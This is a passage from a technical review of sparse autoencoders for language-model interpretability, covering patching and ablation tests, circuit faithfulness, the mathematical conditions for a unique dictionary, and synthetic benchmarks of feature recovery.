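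A search algorithm chose the order in which to patch the latents, so that each patch would bring the predictions closer to the target. Patching latents brought the predictions equally close with fewer patches and smaller changes than patching principal components, the perpendicular directions that account for the most variance. A dictionary trained without a sparsity penalty had no such advantage, so the sparse dictionary seems to concentrate the relevant information in fewer directions. However, patching with sparser dictionaries could not bring the predictions as close to the target overall. The patching formula leaves the first sentence's reconstruction error in place, and that error can still contain information about Bob.

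*RAVEL* (2024) adds a test of whether editing one fact leaves others unchanged. In Karvonen and colleagues' version for SAEs, the researcher encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo" and copies some of Tokyo's latents into Paris. The model should then output that Paris is in Japan but that people there still speak French. The cause score measures the intended change, the isolation score measures how well other facts are preserved, and the overall score is their average. *RAVEL* notes that the model itself may not keep two facts fully separate, so a low score does not always mean that the dictionary is bad.

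A training procedure selects the latents to copy by learning a mask that makes the edit work, so the choice of latents depends on the output even though their directions do not. When Hoang and colleagues applied this procedure to the country a city is in, it selected 12,900 of about 65,000 latents in a ReLU SAE, 2,828 in a TopK SAE and 3,654 in a Matryoshka SAE. An edit to thousands of latents may succeed even if none of them represents "country" by itself. This may help explain why SAEs with soft-frozen decoders could match ordinary ones on this score.

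### Necessity and sufficiency

*Sparse Feature Circuits* extends patching from one layer to a whole network. The aim is to find the circuit, meaning the set of latents across all layers, that produces a behaviour. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs throughout Pythia-70M and tested how the model chooses a singular or plural verb. For the inputs "The teacher" and "The teachers", they measured the model's preference for "are" over "is":

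m = log P(are) − log P(is)

A latent's indirect effect is the change in m when the latent takes its value from the plural input while the model processes the singular one. There are far too many latents to patch one by one, so the team estimated the effect from the gradient:

effect ≈ (gradient of m with respect to the latent) × (plural value − singular value)

One backward pass gives this estimate for every latent. The estimate was too low in the earliest parts of the network, so they averaged the gradient over ten points between the two values. They kept the latents with the largest effects and also treated each SAE's reconstruction error as a possible part of the circuit.

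They then tested the circuit in two ways. The test of sufficiency keeps the circuit and sets everything else to its average value. If the preference for the right verb is 4.0 in the full model, 0.5 with everything averaged, and 2.25 with only the circuit kept, the circuit restores half of the difference, for a "faithfulness" of 0.5. The test of necessity removes the circuit and keeps the rest. If the preference disappears, at least part of the circuit is necessary for it.

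Fewer than 100 latents and error terms were enough for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to reach half. Removing a few of those latents and error terms eliminated the performance, while hundreds of neurons had to be removed for the same effect.

The error terms complicate this comparison because each one is a whole vector and can hold much more information than a neuron. They accounted for only 1–15% of the variance in activations, yet removing those in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. Removing those in the attention and MLP outputs did less damage. A small reconstruction error can therefore contain information that the model depends on, and the latents do not fully explain a circuit that works only with its error terms. Reporting results with and without the error terms addresses this. The part that people could interpret was also limited.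 For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", the team annotated a circuit of 86 latents and error terms with a faithfulness of 0.21.

Redundancy is another reason to run both tests. Suppose latents A and B each take the value 1 when the subject is plural, and a later layer combines them and predicts "are" if the result is 1.

| How the later layer combines them | Nothing removed | A removed | B removed | Both removed |
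|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough: min(A + B, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both are needed: max(A + B − 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a layer needs only one of two latents, either is sufficient, so ablating them one at a time has no effect. A researcher might then wrongly conclude that the model uses neither. When the layer needs both, neither is sufficient alone. Researchers can distinguish these cases from latents that the model ignores by ablating the two together and then restoring them one at a time.

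Real models can be redundant in many ways. For example, several latents may each respond to a different portion of Arabic text, and *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) mentions backup components that are normally inactive but take over when another part of the model is altered. An ablation that leaves the output unchanged is therefore weak evidence that the latent is unused. If the output does change, it depends on the latent as long as everything else stays the same. A successful sufficiency test shows that the latents can produce the behaviour when everything else is set to values the researcher chose, such as averages. Even a latent that passes both tests may be a mixture of several features.

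### Do latents have the effect their descriptions suggest?

Marks and colleagues also tested whether their interpretations of latents predicted the effect of ablating them. They trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses on biased data like SCR's, in which all the professors were male and all the nurses female. They then inspected the 67 latents in the classifier's circuit, judged 55 irrelevant to profession, and ablated those. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while its accuracy when scored against gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. Using gender labels to choose 55 latents gave the same accuracy on profession. The researchers' interpretations therefore predicted the effect of ablating the latents, at least as a group.

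Hoang and colleagues looked for latents that support an operation rather than represent a topic. In one task, Gemma-2-2B had to copy a word that followed an earlier random sequence. In another, it had to apply invented rules such as "every storpist is a stopin". For each task, they selected the latents that fired on at least 90% of the prompts, regardless of the words used, and ablated them all at once using the error-preserving formula.

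They used only prompts that the model had answered correctly, so any disturbance could only lower its accuracy from 100%. They therefore needed a control, and repeated each ablation with 20 random sets of the same number of latents, which fired about as often and as strongly as the original ones.

| SAE and task | Latents ablated | Accuracy without them | Accuracy without random latents |
|---|---|---|---|
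| ReLU, copying | 5 | 95.7% | 98.3% |
| TopK, copying | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| TopK, matching words to labels | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Matryoshka, invented rules | 20 | 17.9% | 92.1% |

In most cases the selected latents clearly matter more than the random ones. But for copying with the ReLU SAE, random latents account for 1.7 of the 4.3 percentage points lost. A study without controls would have attributed the whole drop to the selected latents. A stricter control would also match the length of the total change to the activation, D(z′ − z), because several latents with similar directions add up to a larger change than the same number of unrelated ones.

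The team then asked whether a latent has the same effect wherever it fires. They removed single latents in up to 64 contexts each and recorded how the logits of all tokens changed. The immediate change to the activation always lies along the latent's direction, but later layers can turn it into different changes in the output. Of the 10,632 latents that were selected with the country mask and had enough data, only 25 had effects that pointed consistently in one direction. Of the 239 latents selected for the other tasks, only three did.

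This is expected for copying, because a latent that helps the model copy must promote "apple" in one context and "car" in another. It can be a real feature without favouring any particular word. The result for countries is more surprising. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing a latent for France might raise the score of "Japan" in one sentence and of "Spanish" in another. The latent could still support "France" every time, because their measure covers the whole vocabulary, not just the expected answer.

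The measure also ignores the size of an effect. Since the mask selected about a fifth of the ReLU dictionary, many of the latents may hardly matter for countries, and the direction of a tiny effect means little. The team also didn't select latents for having good descriptions, so the study can't be used to estimate how often a readable latent behaves unpredictably. Liu and colleagues came closer to measuring this when they compared activating text with promoted words and found mostly different concepts, though they relied on a language model's judgement.

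A latent can also match a feature without having any causal effect. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) audited SAEs trained on artificial data with known features. It reports that up to 77% of the features that a poor SAE appeared to recover were causally inert, as were 9% in an excellent one. Some of the inert latents matched the true feature direction almost perfectly. When two features pointed in opposite directions, a latent could be useless for detecting its feature but highly effective for steering it, so successful steering doesn't prove that a latent fires when its feature is present.

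### Unnatural activations and dormant pathways

*RAVEL* cautions that most conceivable interventions give a model internal values that no input would produce. Fixing the Arabic latent at its maximum while the model processes a list of numbers is an extreme example. Ablation is usually milder, because a latent is already zero on most tokens. But ablating the latents for both "singular" and "plural" on the same noun may create a combination that never occurs in real text. The output shows how the model behaves in that unusual state, which may differ from how it normally works.

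It helps to take replacement values from real inputs, as in patching, or to use average values for the same position in a sentence, as Marks and colleagues did. The resulting activation may still be unnatural, because a natural value for one latent may not fit with the other latents on that token. Keeping the reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a natural activation either, as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out.

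Makelov and colleagues describe a case in which an edit produces exactly the expected output through a pathway the model was not using. The three-number sentiment example in the introduction is one such case. Its direction combined two of the numbers. One differs between inputs but has no effect on the output, and the other is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but normally stays at zero.

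Patching either number alone would not change the output, because the output does not depend on the first number and the second is zero for both inputs. Patching along the combined direction does change it, because the first number differs between the inputs and the patch transfers that difference to the second.

The team found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching it changes the output in the desired way. They applied it to the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found to play no significant role in the task. They scored each patch by the share of the model's preference for the correct name that it removed.

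- Patching the whole MLP activation scored −8%, meaning that it slightly strengthened the correct answer.
- Patching the learned direction scored 46.7%.
- Patching the same direction without the part that the MLP's output weights ignore scored 13.5%.

The MLP has 3,072 hidden units but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations have no effect on its output. The score of a direction learned in the residual stream fell much less under a similar check, from 140.7% to 127.5%. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend looking for directions in the residual stream and testing more than their effect on the output.

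Wu and colleagues dispute that the MLP direction is an illusion, according to Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) in *Whose Effect Is It?*. Makelov and colleagues themselves acknowledge another possible description, in which the MLP contains two directions that the model does use but whose effects cancel out. They consider this less likely, partly because they found similar directions even after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

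Tanyel and Ayvaz prove a more general result. If one splits an activation into orthogonal parts and patches each separately, the resulting changes in the output sum, to a first approximation, to the change from patching the whole activation. One part's effect can therefore exceed the total effect only if the rest changes the output in the opposite direction. In the GPT-2 example, the MLP's other directions would together contribute about −55%.

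They also show that the training objective favours such parts. On movie reviews, they trained a direction at the last step before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, with an objective that rewarded ever larger effects. Patching this direction moved the output three times as far as patching the whole activation did. An objective whose target was the effect of the whole activation removed most of the excess. A larger effect is therefore not better evidence, and the effect of patching the whole activation is a natural reference point.

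An SAE is less likely to learn a misleading direction of this kind, because its training does not reward effects on the output. If half of a latent's direction were dormant, other latents would have to cancel that half every time the latent fired, making the reconstruction less sparse. But the risk returns when researchers search through thousands of latents for a combination that produces the desired answer, as the RAVEL mask does, and it is greatest for SAEs trained inside an MLP. In the transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied, 512 neurons feed a residual stream of 128 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the space the dictionary covers has no effect on the output. For such an SAE, researchers can remove the part of the combined edit D(z′ − z) that has no effect on the output, repeat the test, and compare both results with the effect of patching the whole activation.

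## Mathematical conditions for recovering a unique dictionary

Mathematicians have studied whether a set of activations determines its dictionary. Suppose that activations are sparse sums of feature directions. If only one dictionary can reconstruct them with the same sparsity, an SAE that does so has found the features. If several dictionaries can, good reconstruction isn't enough to identify the right one.

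The order of the latents and the scale of each direction always remain ambiguous. Neither affects what the latents mean, so "unique" here means unique apart from order and scale.

### Unique codes for a known dictionary

An easier problem is to find the latent values z for each activation when we already know the dictionary D. These values are the activation's code. Suppose every code has at most k nonzero values. If two different codes z and z′ gave the same activation, D(z − z′) would be zero. Since z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero values, some set of at most 2k directions in D would be linearly dependent, meaning that one of them is a weighted sum of the others. The code is therefore unique if every set of 2k directions is linearly independent. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) states this condition using the spark, which is the smallest number of directions in D that are linearly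 dependent, and requires k to be less than half the spark.

Three directions in a plane at 120 degrees to one another have a spark of 3, so the condition guarantees unique codes only when one latent is active. With two active, the code may not be unique. Because d₁ + d₂ = −d₃, the same activation can be written using the first two directions or using a negative multiple of the third. Most SAEs allow only nonnegative values, which rules out the second code, so the condition can be stricter than necessary.

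Independence alone is not enough when the data are noisy, because a tiny error can greatly change the code if the directions are nearly dependent. The restricted isometry property measures the margin of safety. Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, define the constant δₛ as the smallest number for which

(1 − δₛ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δₛ)‖z‖²

holds for every code z with at most s nonzero values. A dictionary has the property if this constant is small enough, which means that decoding roughly preserves the length of sparse codes. With directions at right angles it would preserve the length exactly. For two unit directions with cosine c, δ₂ is simply the size of c. Codes with k active latents are unique if δ₂ₖ is below 1, and under a stricter condition, minimising the L1 norm is certain to find them. *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements* extends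 the guarantee to noisy data.

Checking these conditions on a large dictionary is generally infeasible because there are too many sets of directions. A cruder test uses only the largest cosine μ between any two directions. If (2k − 1)μ < 1, any 2k directions are linearly independent, so codes with up to k active latents are unique. Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B with 73,728 latents in 2,304 dimensions. If the directions were random, the largest cosine would be about 0.13, and the test would guarantee unique codes for up to 4 active latents. The most evenly spread arrangement possible has a largest cosine of about 0.02, which would raise the limit to 24, still far below the 160 latents active on an average token in some of those SAEs.

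Codes can be unique even if they fail this test. *The Sparsity Gap* (2010) explains that the limit, which grows with the square root of the dimension, can't be raised for arbitrary codes, but that typical codes over random directions stay unique far beyond it. Candes and Tao's results show how conservative such theorems are. For a random dictionary with twice as many directions as dimensions, their theorem covers codes with up to 0.023% of the latents active, but in their experiments recovery worked up to about 17%.

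### Unique dictionaries

In dictionary learning, we have to find both the directions and the codes. Hillar and Sommer (2011) prove in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that the data determine both under three conditions.

- **Sparse codes:** at most k of the m features are active at once.
- **Directions that are not too alike:** every set of 2k directions is independent.
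- **Rich data:** for every possible set of k features, the data include k + 1 activations with randomly chosen strengths.

With six features and two active at a time, there are 15 pairs, so 45 activations are enough. With 4,096 features and 40 active at a time, the same formula gives about 10⁹⁸ activations, far more than any model will ever produce.

*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) shows that the data need not contain every combination of features, and its results also allow for noise. Seeing m combinations can be enough, such as each group of k neighbours when the features are arranged in a ring, though the theorem then requires many more activations per combination. The combinations must have the "singleton intersection property", which means that the sets containing a given feature have only that feature in common.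 For example, if "dog" appears once with "snow" and once with "music", the two sets share only "dog".

Their guarantee also limits the size of the dictionary. When features appear only in combinations, the dictionary must have fewer than twice as many latents as there are true features, and often the two numbers must be much closer. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so nobody can check whether a dictionary meets this limit. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves a result for an unknown number of features, identifying the smallest set of features that could have produced the data.

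These conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary. *Local Identification of Overcomplete Dictionaries* (2014) proves that a training objective can have an optimum close to the true dictionary even when the codes are too dense for the spark condition. That optimum is only local, so a method that starts elsewhere may not find it.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a guarantee for SAEs. As features become extremely rare, the true directions become an optimal solution, provided that no two of them have a positive cosine. Almost every activation then contains at most one feature, and the interference it causes in other latents is never positive, so ReLU removes it. An n-dimensional space can hold at most 2n directions that meet this condition, but researchers routinely train SAEs with 32n or 64n latents.

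### Conditions that a language model probably violates

A language model may violate all three of Hillar and Sommer's conditions. Some latents in Gemma 2 are active on 10% to 50% of tokens, which is not very sparse. Directions for related concepts, such as the months of the year, are probably much more similar than random directions. The data are also unlikely to be rich enough, because many concepts occur only alongside broader ones. Every labrador is a dog and every dog is an animal, so every set that contains "labrador" also contains "dog" and "animal".

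The simplest failure occurs when two features always fire together. Suppose every recipe in a dataset is in French and all the French text consists of recipes. Let p and q be orthogonal unit vectors for the recipe and French features. If both features always have the same strength s, every activation that contains them is s(p + q). These activations lie on a single line, and p and q can't be determined from them because p + q is also the sum of infinitely many other pairs of vectors. Using two separate latents would give an L1 penalty of 2s, while using one latent along p + q gives only √2 s. The SAE therefore learns a latent for French recipes, even if later layers read the two directions separately. If the two strengths varied independently, the activations would spread over part of a plane, but many pairs of directions in that plane could still reconstruct them.

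Adding an English recipe and a French news report to the data would help separate the two features. Nested concepts have no such exceptions, and the SAE can learn the wrong dictionary even though it has room for the right one. Let p now be the direction for "animal" and c the direction for "dog", again at right angles and of length one. A cat gives the activation p, and a dog gives p + c. An alternative dictionary keeps p but replaces c with the unit direction (p + c)/√2.

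| Input | L1 cost with latents p and c | L1 cost with latents p and (p + c)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat: p | 1 | 1 |
| Dog: p + c | 1 + 1 = 2 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both inputs perfectly, so the choice between them depends on the sparsity penalty, which is lower for the wrong dictionary however rare dogs are. Penalising the number of active latents would not help, because the wrong dictionary also needs only one latent for a dog instead of two. Its "animal" latent does not activate on dogs, a problem called absorption that researchers have also measured in language models.

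### What an optimal dictionary must look like

Dorrell (2026) shows in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that the animal example is an instance of a general rule. The paper studies an idealised problem that keeps the usual L1 penalty but replaces the encoder with a perfect search for the codes, so any remaining failure must come from the objective.

He derives a condition that every pair of latents in an optimal dictionary must meet. The second latent's values are rescaled by subtracting their mean and dividing by the distance from the mean to the minimum. If θ is the angle between the two latents' directions, −cos θ must lie within the range of these rescaled values when the first latent is off.

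For example, suppose a "dog" latent has the value 1 on 5% of inputs and 0 on the rest. Its mean is 0.05, so its rescaled value is −1 when it is off and 19 when it is on. Dogs appear only with animals, so the rescaled value is always −1 while the "animal" latent is off. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, so the two directions must be identical. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain separate latents for a concept and another that occurs only with it. If dogs appeared independently of animals, both −1 and 19 would occur while "animal" was off, and that range would allow any angle between the directions.

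A dictionary can avoid this problem by having one latent for each kind of animal (feature splitting) or by having the "animal" latent activate only for animals that have no latent of their own (absorption). In both cases the latents become mutually exclusive, so the lack of a hierarchy in the dictionary is not evidence that the network lacks one.

Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 Small and found no violations among about 14 million pairs of latents on text like the SAE's training data. On French and German Wikipedia and on code, some pairs violated it. For instance, a latent for French loan words is rare in English, but in French text it fired every time a latent for "as" or "like" did. The SAE had learned latents close to optimal for its training text. Passing the test is no evidence that the latents match the network's features, since a dictionary with absorption passes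 too.

According to the same theory, if two latents are active on an activation, a single new latent pointing directly at that activation can reconstruct it equally well with a lower L1 penalty. With unlimited latents, the best dictionary under this objective therefore has one latent for every distinct direction in which an activation lies from the offset b. Such a dictionary would be a catalogue of the data rather than the idealised set of features that Bricken and colleagues conjectured.

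A dictionary can also represent one variable in the network with two latents. Dorrell solves the case where activations vary along a single line. With a weak penalty, the optimal dictionary uses one latent if the variable is at its minimum on more than half of the inputs. Otherwise, it uses two latents with opposite directions, one for high values and one for low values. This matches earlier observations that frequently active latents in Gemma 2 came in opposite pairs.

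Dorrell's conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and he tested them only on pairs and on samples of up to 100 latents. The conditions also assume a perfect search for the codes, which ordinary SAEs don't perform.

### Encoders that are too weak or too strong

Finding the sparsest code for an activation is a hard search problem because the best value for one latent depends on which others are active. An SAE's encoder instead computes every latent's value in a single step. An example is a plane with three unit directions, u = (1, 0), v = (0.8, 0.6) and w = (0.8, −0.6), of which only one is present at a time.

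1. The encoder detects u by multiplying the activation by a row of weights and firing if the result exceeds a threshold. If we scale the row so that it returns 1 for u, it must have the form (1, t).
2. The row returns 0.8 + 0.6t for v and 0.8 − 0.6t for w. These average 0.8, so at least one of them is 0.8 or more, whatever t is.
3. If that direction is present with strength 2, the row returns at least 1.6.
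4. Any threshold low enough for the latent to fire on u therefore also lets it fire when u is absent.

A search would avoid this error because it would find that the activation (1.6, 1.2) is exactly 2v. In general, as Shi and colleagues explain, the number of dimensions needed to recover every combination of k active features grows almost as fast as k² with a single linear map. With a sparse solver, it grows only in proportion to k, apart from a logarithmic factor.

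Bricken and colleagues chose a weak encoder because they worried that a strong solver might find features that the network itself can't read. Shi and colleagues describe a related result about random one-layer networks with on-off inputs. If such a network has enough neurons, one can read off whether any two inputs are both on, although nobody trained the network to compute this. Being able to decode something is therefore not evidence that the network uses it.

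But a one-layer encoder only roughly approximates what the network can read. Later layers can combine information over several steps, so they might use a feature that a single step can't detect.

### Changing the SAE to make it identifiable

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) try to bring SAEs closer to the conditions of the classical theorems. They call an SAE identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data would produce nearly the same dictionary and the same codes, apart from order and sign. They can test this without knowing the true features.

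The codes can vary even when the dictionary directions are stable. A simplified version of their proof uses a dictionary with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1, 1) is the sum of the first two and also about 0.71 times the sum of the last two. Two TopK SAEs with this dictionary and k = 2 could therefore reconstruct (1, 1) equally well while activating completely different latents.

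Nelson and colleagues make three changes to a TopK SAE.

- **Signed values:** the SAE keeps the k values that are largest in size, whether positive or negative, so it no longer needs separate latents for opposite directions.
- **A penalty on similar directions:** for each activation, the penalty considers the 2k latents with the largest values before the SAE discards any, and pushes their directions towards right angles. For two directions with cosine c, the penalty is c².
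- **A multistep encoder:** the encoder revises its code five times, taking the previous code into account.

The penalty approximates the restricted isometry property only for combinations of latents that occur in the data, so it requires little enough compute to use in training. Nelson and colleagues prove that if two SAEs satisfy this weaker property, have sufficiently varied codes and reconstruct almost perfectly, then their dictionaries and codes nearly match. While checking the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step, they found that one assumption about the variety of the codes was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one.

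Nelson and colleagues tested the changes on artificial data with 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions. They measured the overlap between two training runs by dividing the number of latents active in both by the number active in either. With signed values alone, the overlap was 0.49. Running a sparse solver on the same dictionaries raised it to 0.91, so the encoder was the main obstacle. With all three changes, the overlap reached 0.997.

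The results on activations from Pythia-160M, with 4,096 latents of which 40 were active, were much less clear.

| SAE | Reconstruction error | Overlap of active latents | Similarity of dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.398 | 0.813 |
| Signed values | 0.177 | 0.631 | 0.873 |
| Signed values and penalty | 0.179 | 0.526 | 0.858 |
| All three changes | 0.148 | 0.375 | 0.797 |

An overlap of 0.398 means that about 23 of the 40 active latents match between two runs, and 0.631 means that about 31 do. Using signed values, the simplest change, produced most of the gain. Adding the penalty made the directions less alike, as intended, but reduced the overlap. The multistep encoder gave the best reconstruction. Its active latents overlapped slightly less between runs than those of an ordinary TopK SAE, but their values differed less. The sparse solver also gave less overlap than the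 SAEs' own encoders here, so a weak encoder can't fully explain the mismatch between runs. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution. The changes made little difference to sparse probing, where all four versions scored between 0.906 and 0.909.

Even perfect stability would not eliminate absorption. The theorem's conditions apply to the codes that the SAE learns, which may differ from the network's features. In the animal example, the true code violates these conditions because "dog" never fires without "animal". But if the strengths vary, the dictionary with p and (p + c)/√2 can satisfy them with one active latent per input, so every training run could return the same wrong dictionary. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that their condition can't show that an SAE has recovered the true features.

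### When the premise is in dispute

The classical theorems assume that each data point is a sparse combination of fixed directions. Whether this is true of a language model's activations is still in question. If it is, the theorems give conditions for trusting a dictionary, but they provide no evidence for the assumption itself.

The theorems can still provide evidence against a set of assumptions. If two dictionaries with different directions reconstruct the same activations perfectly from equally few latents, the activations can't meet all the conditions for uniqueness. This argument is weak in practice because SAEs don't reconstruct activations perfectly and may not have reached the best solution.

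One can also check whether a learned dictionary and its codes meet the conditions. Garfinkle and Hillar point out that if they do, the solution is provably unique within the limits set by the noise, although they know of no efficient way to check the conditions in general. Such a proof would show that the activations have only one description this sparse, but not that the network computes with the parts of that description.

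A dictionary can be unique even if its latents don't match the features the network uses. Suppose the network that draws animals from fifty attributes receives requests for a thousand animals, and no two of them give activations in the same direction. A dictionary with one latent per animal can then reconstruct every activation from a single latent. By Hillar and Sommer's theorem for k = 1, no other dictionary of a thousand latents can do this. The dictionary would be provably unique and contain a "giraffe" latent, even though the network would still be drawing giraffes from attributes such as height, furriness and tail length.

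## Tests on data and models whose true features are known

Nobody can check whether a language model meets the mathematical conditions for recovery. Researchers can test dictionary learning more directly by training a dictionary on a case where they already know what it should find, then measuring how much of that it recovers. They can create artificial activations by adding together feature directions they made up. They can also use a model trained on a narrow task, such as predicting the moves of a board game, where they know which variables matter but not how the model represents them.

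### Recovering random directions

Korznikov and colleagues ran a synthetic experiment alongside their work on random dictionaries. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation by adding about 20 of them, with strengths mostly near 1. They trained SAEs of four designs, each with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20 to match the data. For each true feature, they found the latent with the closest direction and checked whether the two had a cosine similarity above 0.8.

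| SAE design | Features recovered, equal firing rates | Features recovered, unequal firing rates |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

With equal rates, BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 features, but the three designs that failed still explained about 67% of the variance. With unequal rates, all four designs explained about 71%.

The unequal rates ranged from about one activation in 16 to one in 300,000, and the SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most frequent features. This helps to explain how they could reconstruct so well. The most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, so an SAE can miss most of the others with little increase in reconstruction error. That explanation doesn't apply when the rates are equal, so in that case the failing SAEs must have found other directions that reconstruct the data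 fairly well.

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK succeeded because its strict limit on the number of latents per activation leaves less room for such alternatives. But its success may depend heavily on the size of that limit. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite another synthetic experiment, with 128 features, in which TopK recovered 98.4% of the features when it kept 20 latents per activation and 23.4% when it kept 50.

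Recovering features may also be harder in this experiment than in a language model. Suppose 20 features are active with strength 1. Random directions in 100 dimensions overlap so much that the activation's projection onto about 40 of the 3,180 inactive directions will also be at least 1. Even an encoder built from the true directions could not pick out the 20 active features in a single step. For 73,728 random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, with 160 active, the same calculation gives only about five such inactive directions. We therefore can't use the result to estimate what share of a language model's features an SAE recovers, but it does show that an SAE can explain 71% of the variance while missing more than 90% of the features.

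### SynthSAEBench

In Korznikov and colleagues' data, every feature fires independently of the others, which is unrealistic for concepts such as "dog" and "animal". Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's *SynthSAEBench* (2026) is a larger benchmark with more of the structure they expect in language. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. It arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees, where a child feature can fire only when its parent does and at most one child of each parent can fire at once. Some features also tend to fire together, and some fire far more often than others.

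The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect a language model's SAE to have fewer latents than the model has features.

- **Mean correlation coefficient (MCC)** measures directions. It pairs each latent with a different feature so that the pairs are as similar as possible overall, then averages the cosine similarities, ignoring their signs.
- **F1** measures firing. It treats each latent as a detector for the feature closest to it in direction. It combines the latent's precision P with its recall R (its sensitivity to the feature) as F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

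A dictionary of 4,096 true directions with the correct values would score 1 on both measures, so its small size doesn't rule out a perfect score. None of the five designs tested came close. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed the activations poorly but did best on both measures, with an F1 of about 0.88 at their best sparsity level. Logistic regression probes, trained on the same activations with labels for the 4,096 most frequent features, averaged 0.974. A linear classifier could therefore use most of the information needed to detect these features, but the SAEs failed to use it. Allowing more latents to fire raised recall but lowered precision.

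The benchmark also showed that a stronger encoder can reconstruct activations well without identifying the true features well. A matching pursuit SAE chooses its latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. It had the best reconstruction of the five designs but poor MCC and F1. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, reconstruction worsened for the other designs but improved for matching pursuit, while its MCC and F1 fell. They infer that it exploits accidental overlaps between features. This gives some support to Bricken and colleagues' preference for a weak encoder, though for a different reason from theirs.

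Several of these patterns also appear in language models, including the strong performance of Matryoshka SAEs in SAEBench and the advantage of supervised probes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take this as evidence that results on their synthetic benchmark transfer to language models. But researchers already knew about these patterns, so predicting a new one would be a better test. Rankings also depend on the structure of the data. Matryoshka SAEs are designed for hierarchical features and do best on data that has them, but on Korznikov and colleagues' independent features they did about as badly as BatchTopK. A good result on one synthetic dataset is therefore weak evidence that a design is better in general.

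### Too few latents

An SAE with fewer latents than there are features would ideally match each latent to one feature and ignore the remaining features. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that mixing features within a latent gives a lower reconstruction error. In one example, an SAE has a single latent and the data contain two orthogonal features, both with strength 1. We can call them "animal" and "dog", because the second occurs only with the first. "Animal" occurs alone in 30% of activations, both occur in 10%, and the other 60% contain neither.

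Let θ be the angle by which the latent's direction tilts from "animal" towards "dog". If the latent always takes the best possible value, the average squared error is

0.3 sin²θ + 0.1(1 − sin 2θ)

The error is 0.10 when the latent points exactly at "animal" (θ = 0) and falls to its minimum of 0.07 at about θ = 17 degrees. Training therefore turns a correct latent into a mixture, which Chanin and colleagues call hedging.

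Hedging can also happen when features aren't nested. If two features tend not to occur together, a latent for one can include a negative amount of the other. A stronger sparsity penalty prevented hedging when the features had a weak positive correlation, but not when they were nested or negatively correlated. Giving each of the correlated features its own latent eliminated hedging in these toy cases.

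Hedging gets worse in smaller dictionaries, while absorption, which comes from the pressure for sparsity, gets worse in larger ones. Matryoshka SAEs have a similar tradeoff because their smallest groups of latents are in effect very small dictionaries.

Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in Gemma-2-2B by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and continuing its training. If an old latent contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, it should lose that part, so its direction should change along the new latents' directions. They compared this change with the change along 64 random directions, and also trained a copy of the SAE without the extra latents to rule out the effect of longer training. The old latents changed more along the new latents' directions than along the random ones. This difference was largest in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer and remained at 65,536.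 The result is consistent with hedging, but without knowing Gemma's features, they can't confirm that the old latents became purer.

### The wrong sparsity

Even a dictionary with a latent for every feature can learn mixtures of features if too few latents are allowed to fire at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested this in *Sparse but Wrong* by training BatchTopK SAEs with three values of L0. The data had 50 features at right angles to one another in 100 dimensions, so they did not interfere. An average of 11 features were active at a time, and their firings were correlated.

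- At 11, the SAE recovered every feature.
- At 5, every latent was a mixture of correlated features.
- At 18, many latents were correct, but others were mixtures.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also built an SAE from the true directions and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, while the trained SAE with the same L0 and the wrong directions had an error of 2.73. The correct dictionary would therefore look worse on a plot of reconstruction error against L0, which is a common way to compare designs. They also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error. In a smaller example with five features and a true L0 of 2, they started an SAE at the correct solution with its L0 set to 1.8, and training moved it away.

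Starting with a high L0 and lowering it to the correct value during training worked well, but starting too low and raising it left many latents as mixtures of features.

In a language model, nobody knows the correct L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating it from the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of latents, because latents that contain parts of the same features are more alike. In the 50-feature experiment, this average was lowest at the true L0 of 11. For SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probing worked best near that L0. Many publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100, so their latents may be mixtures.

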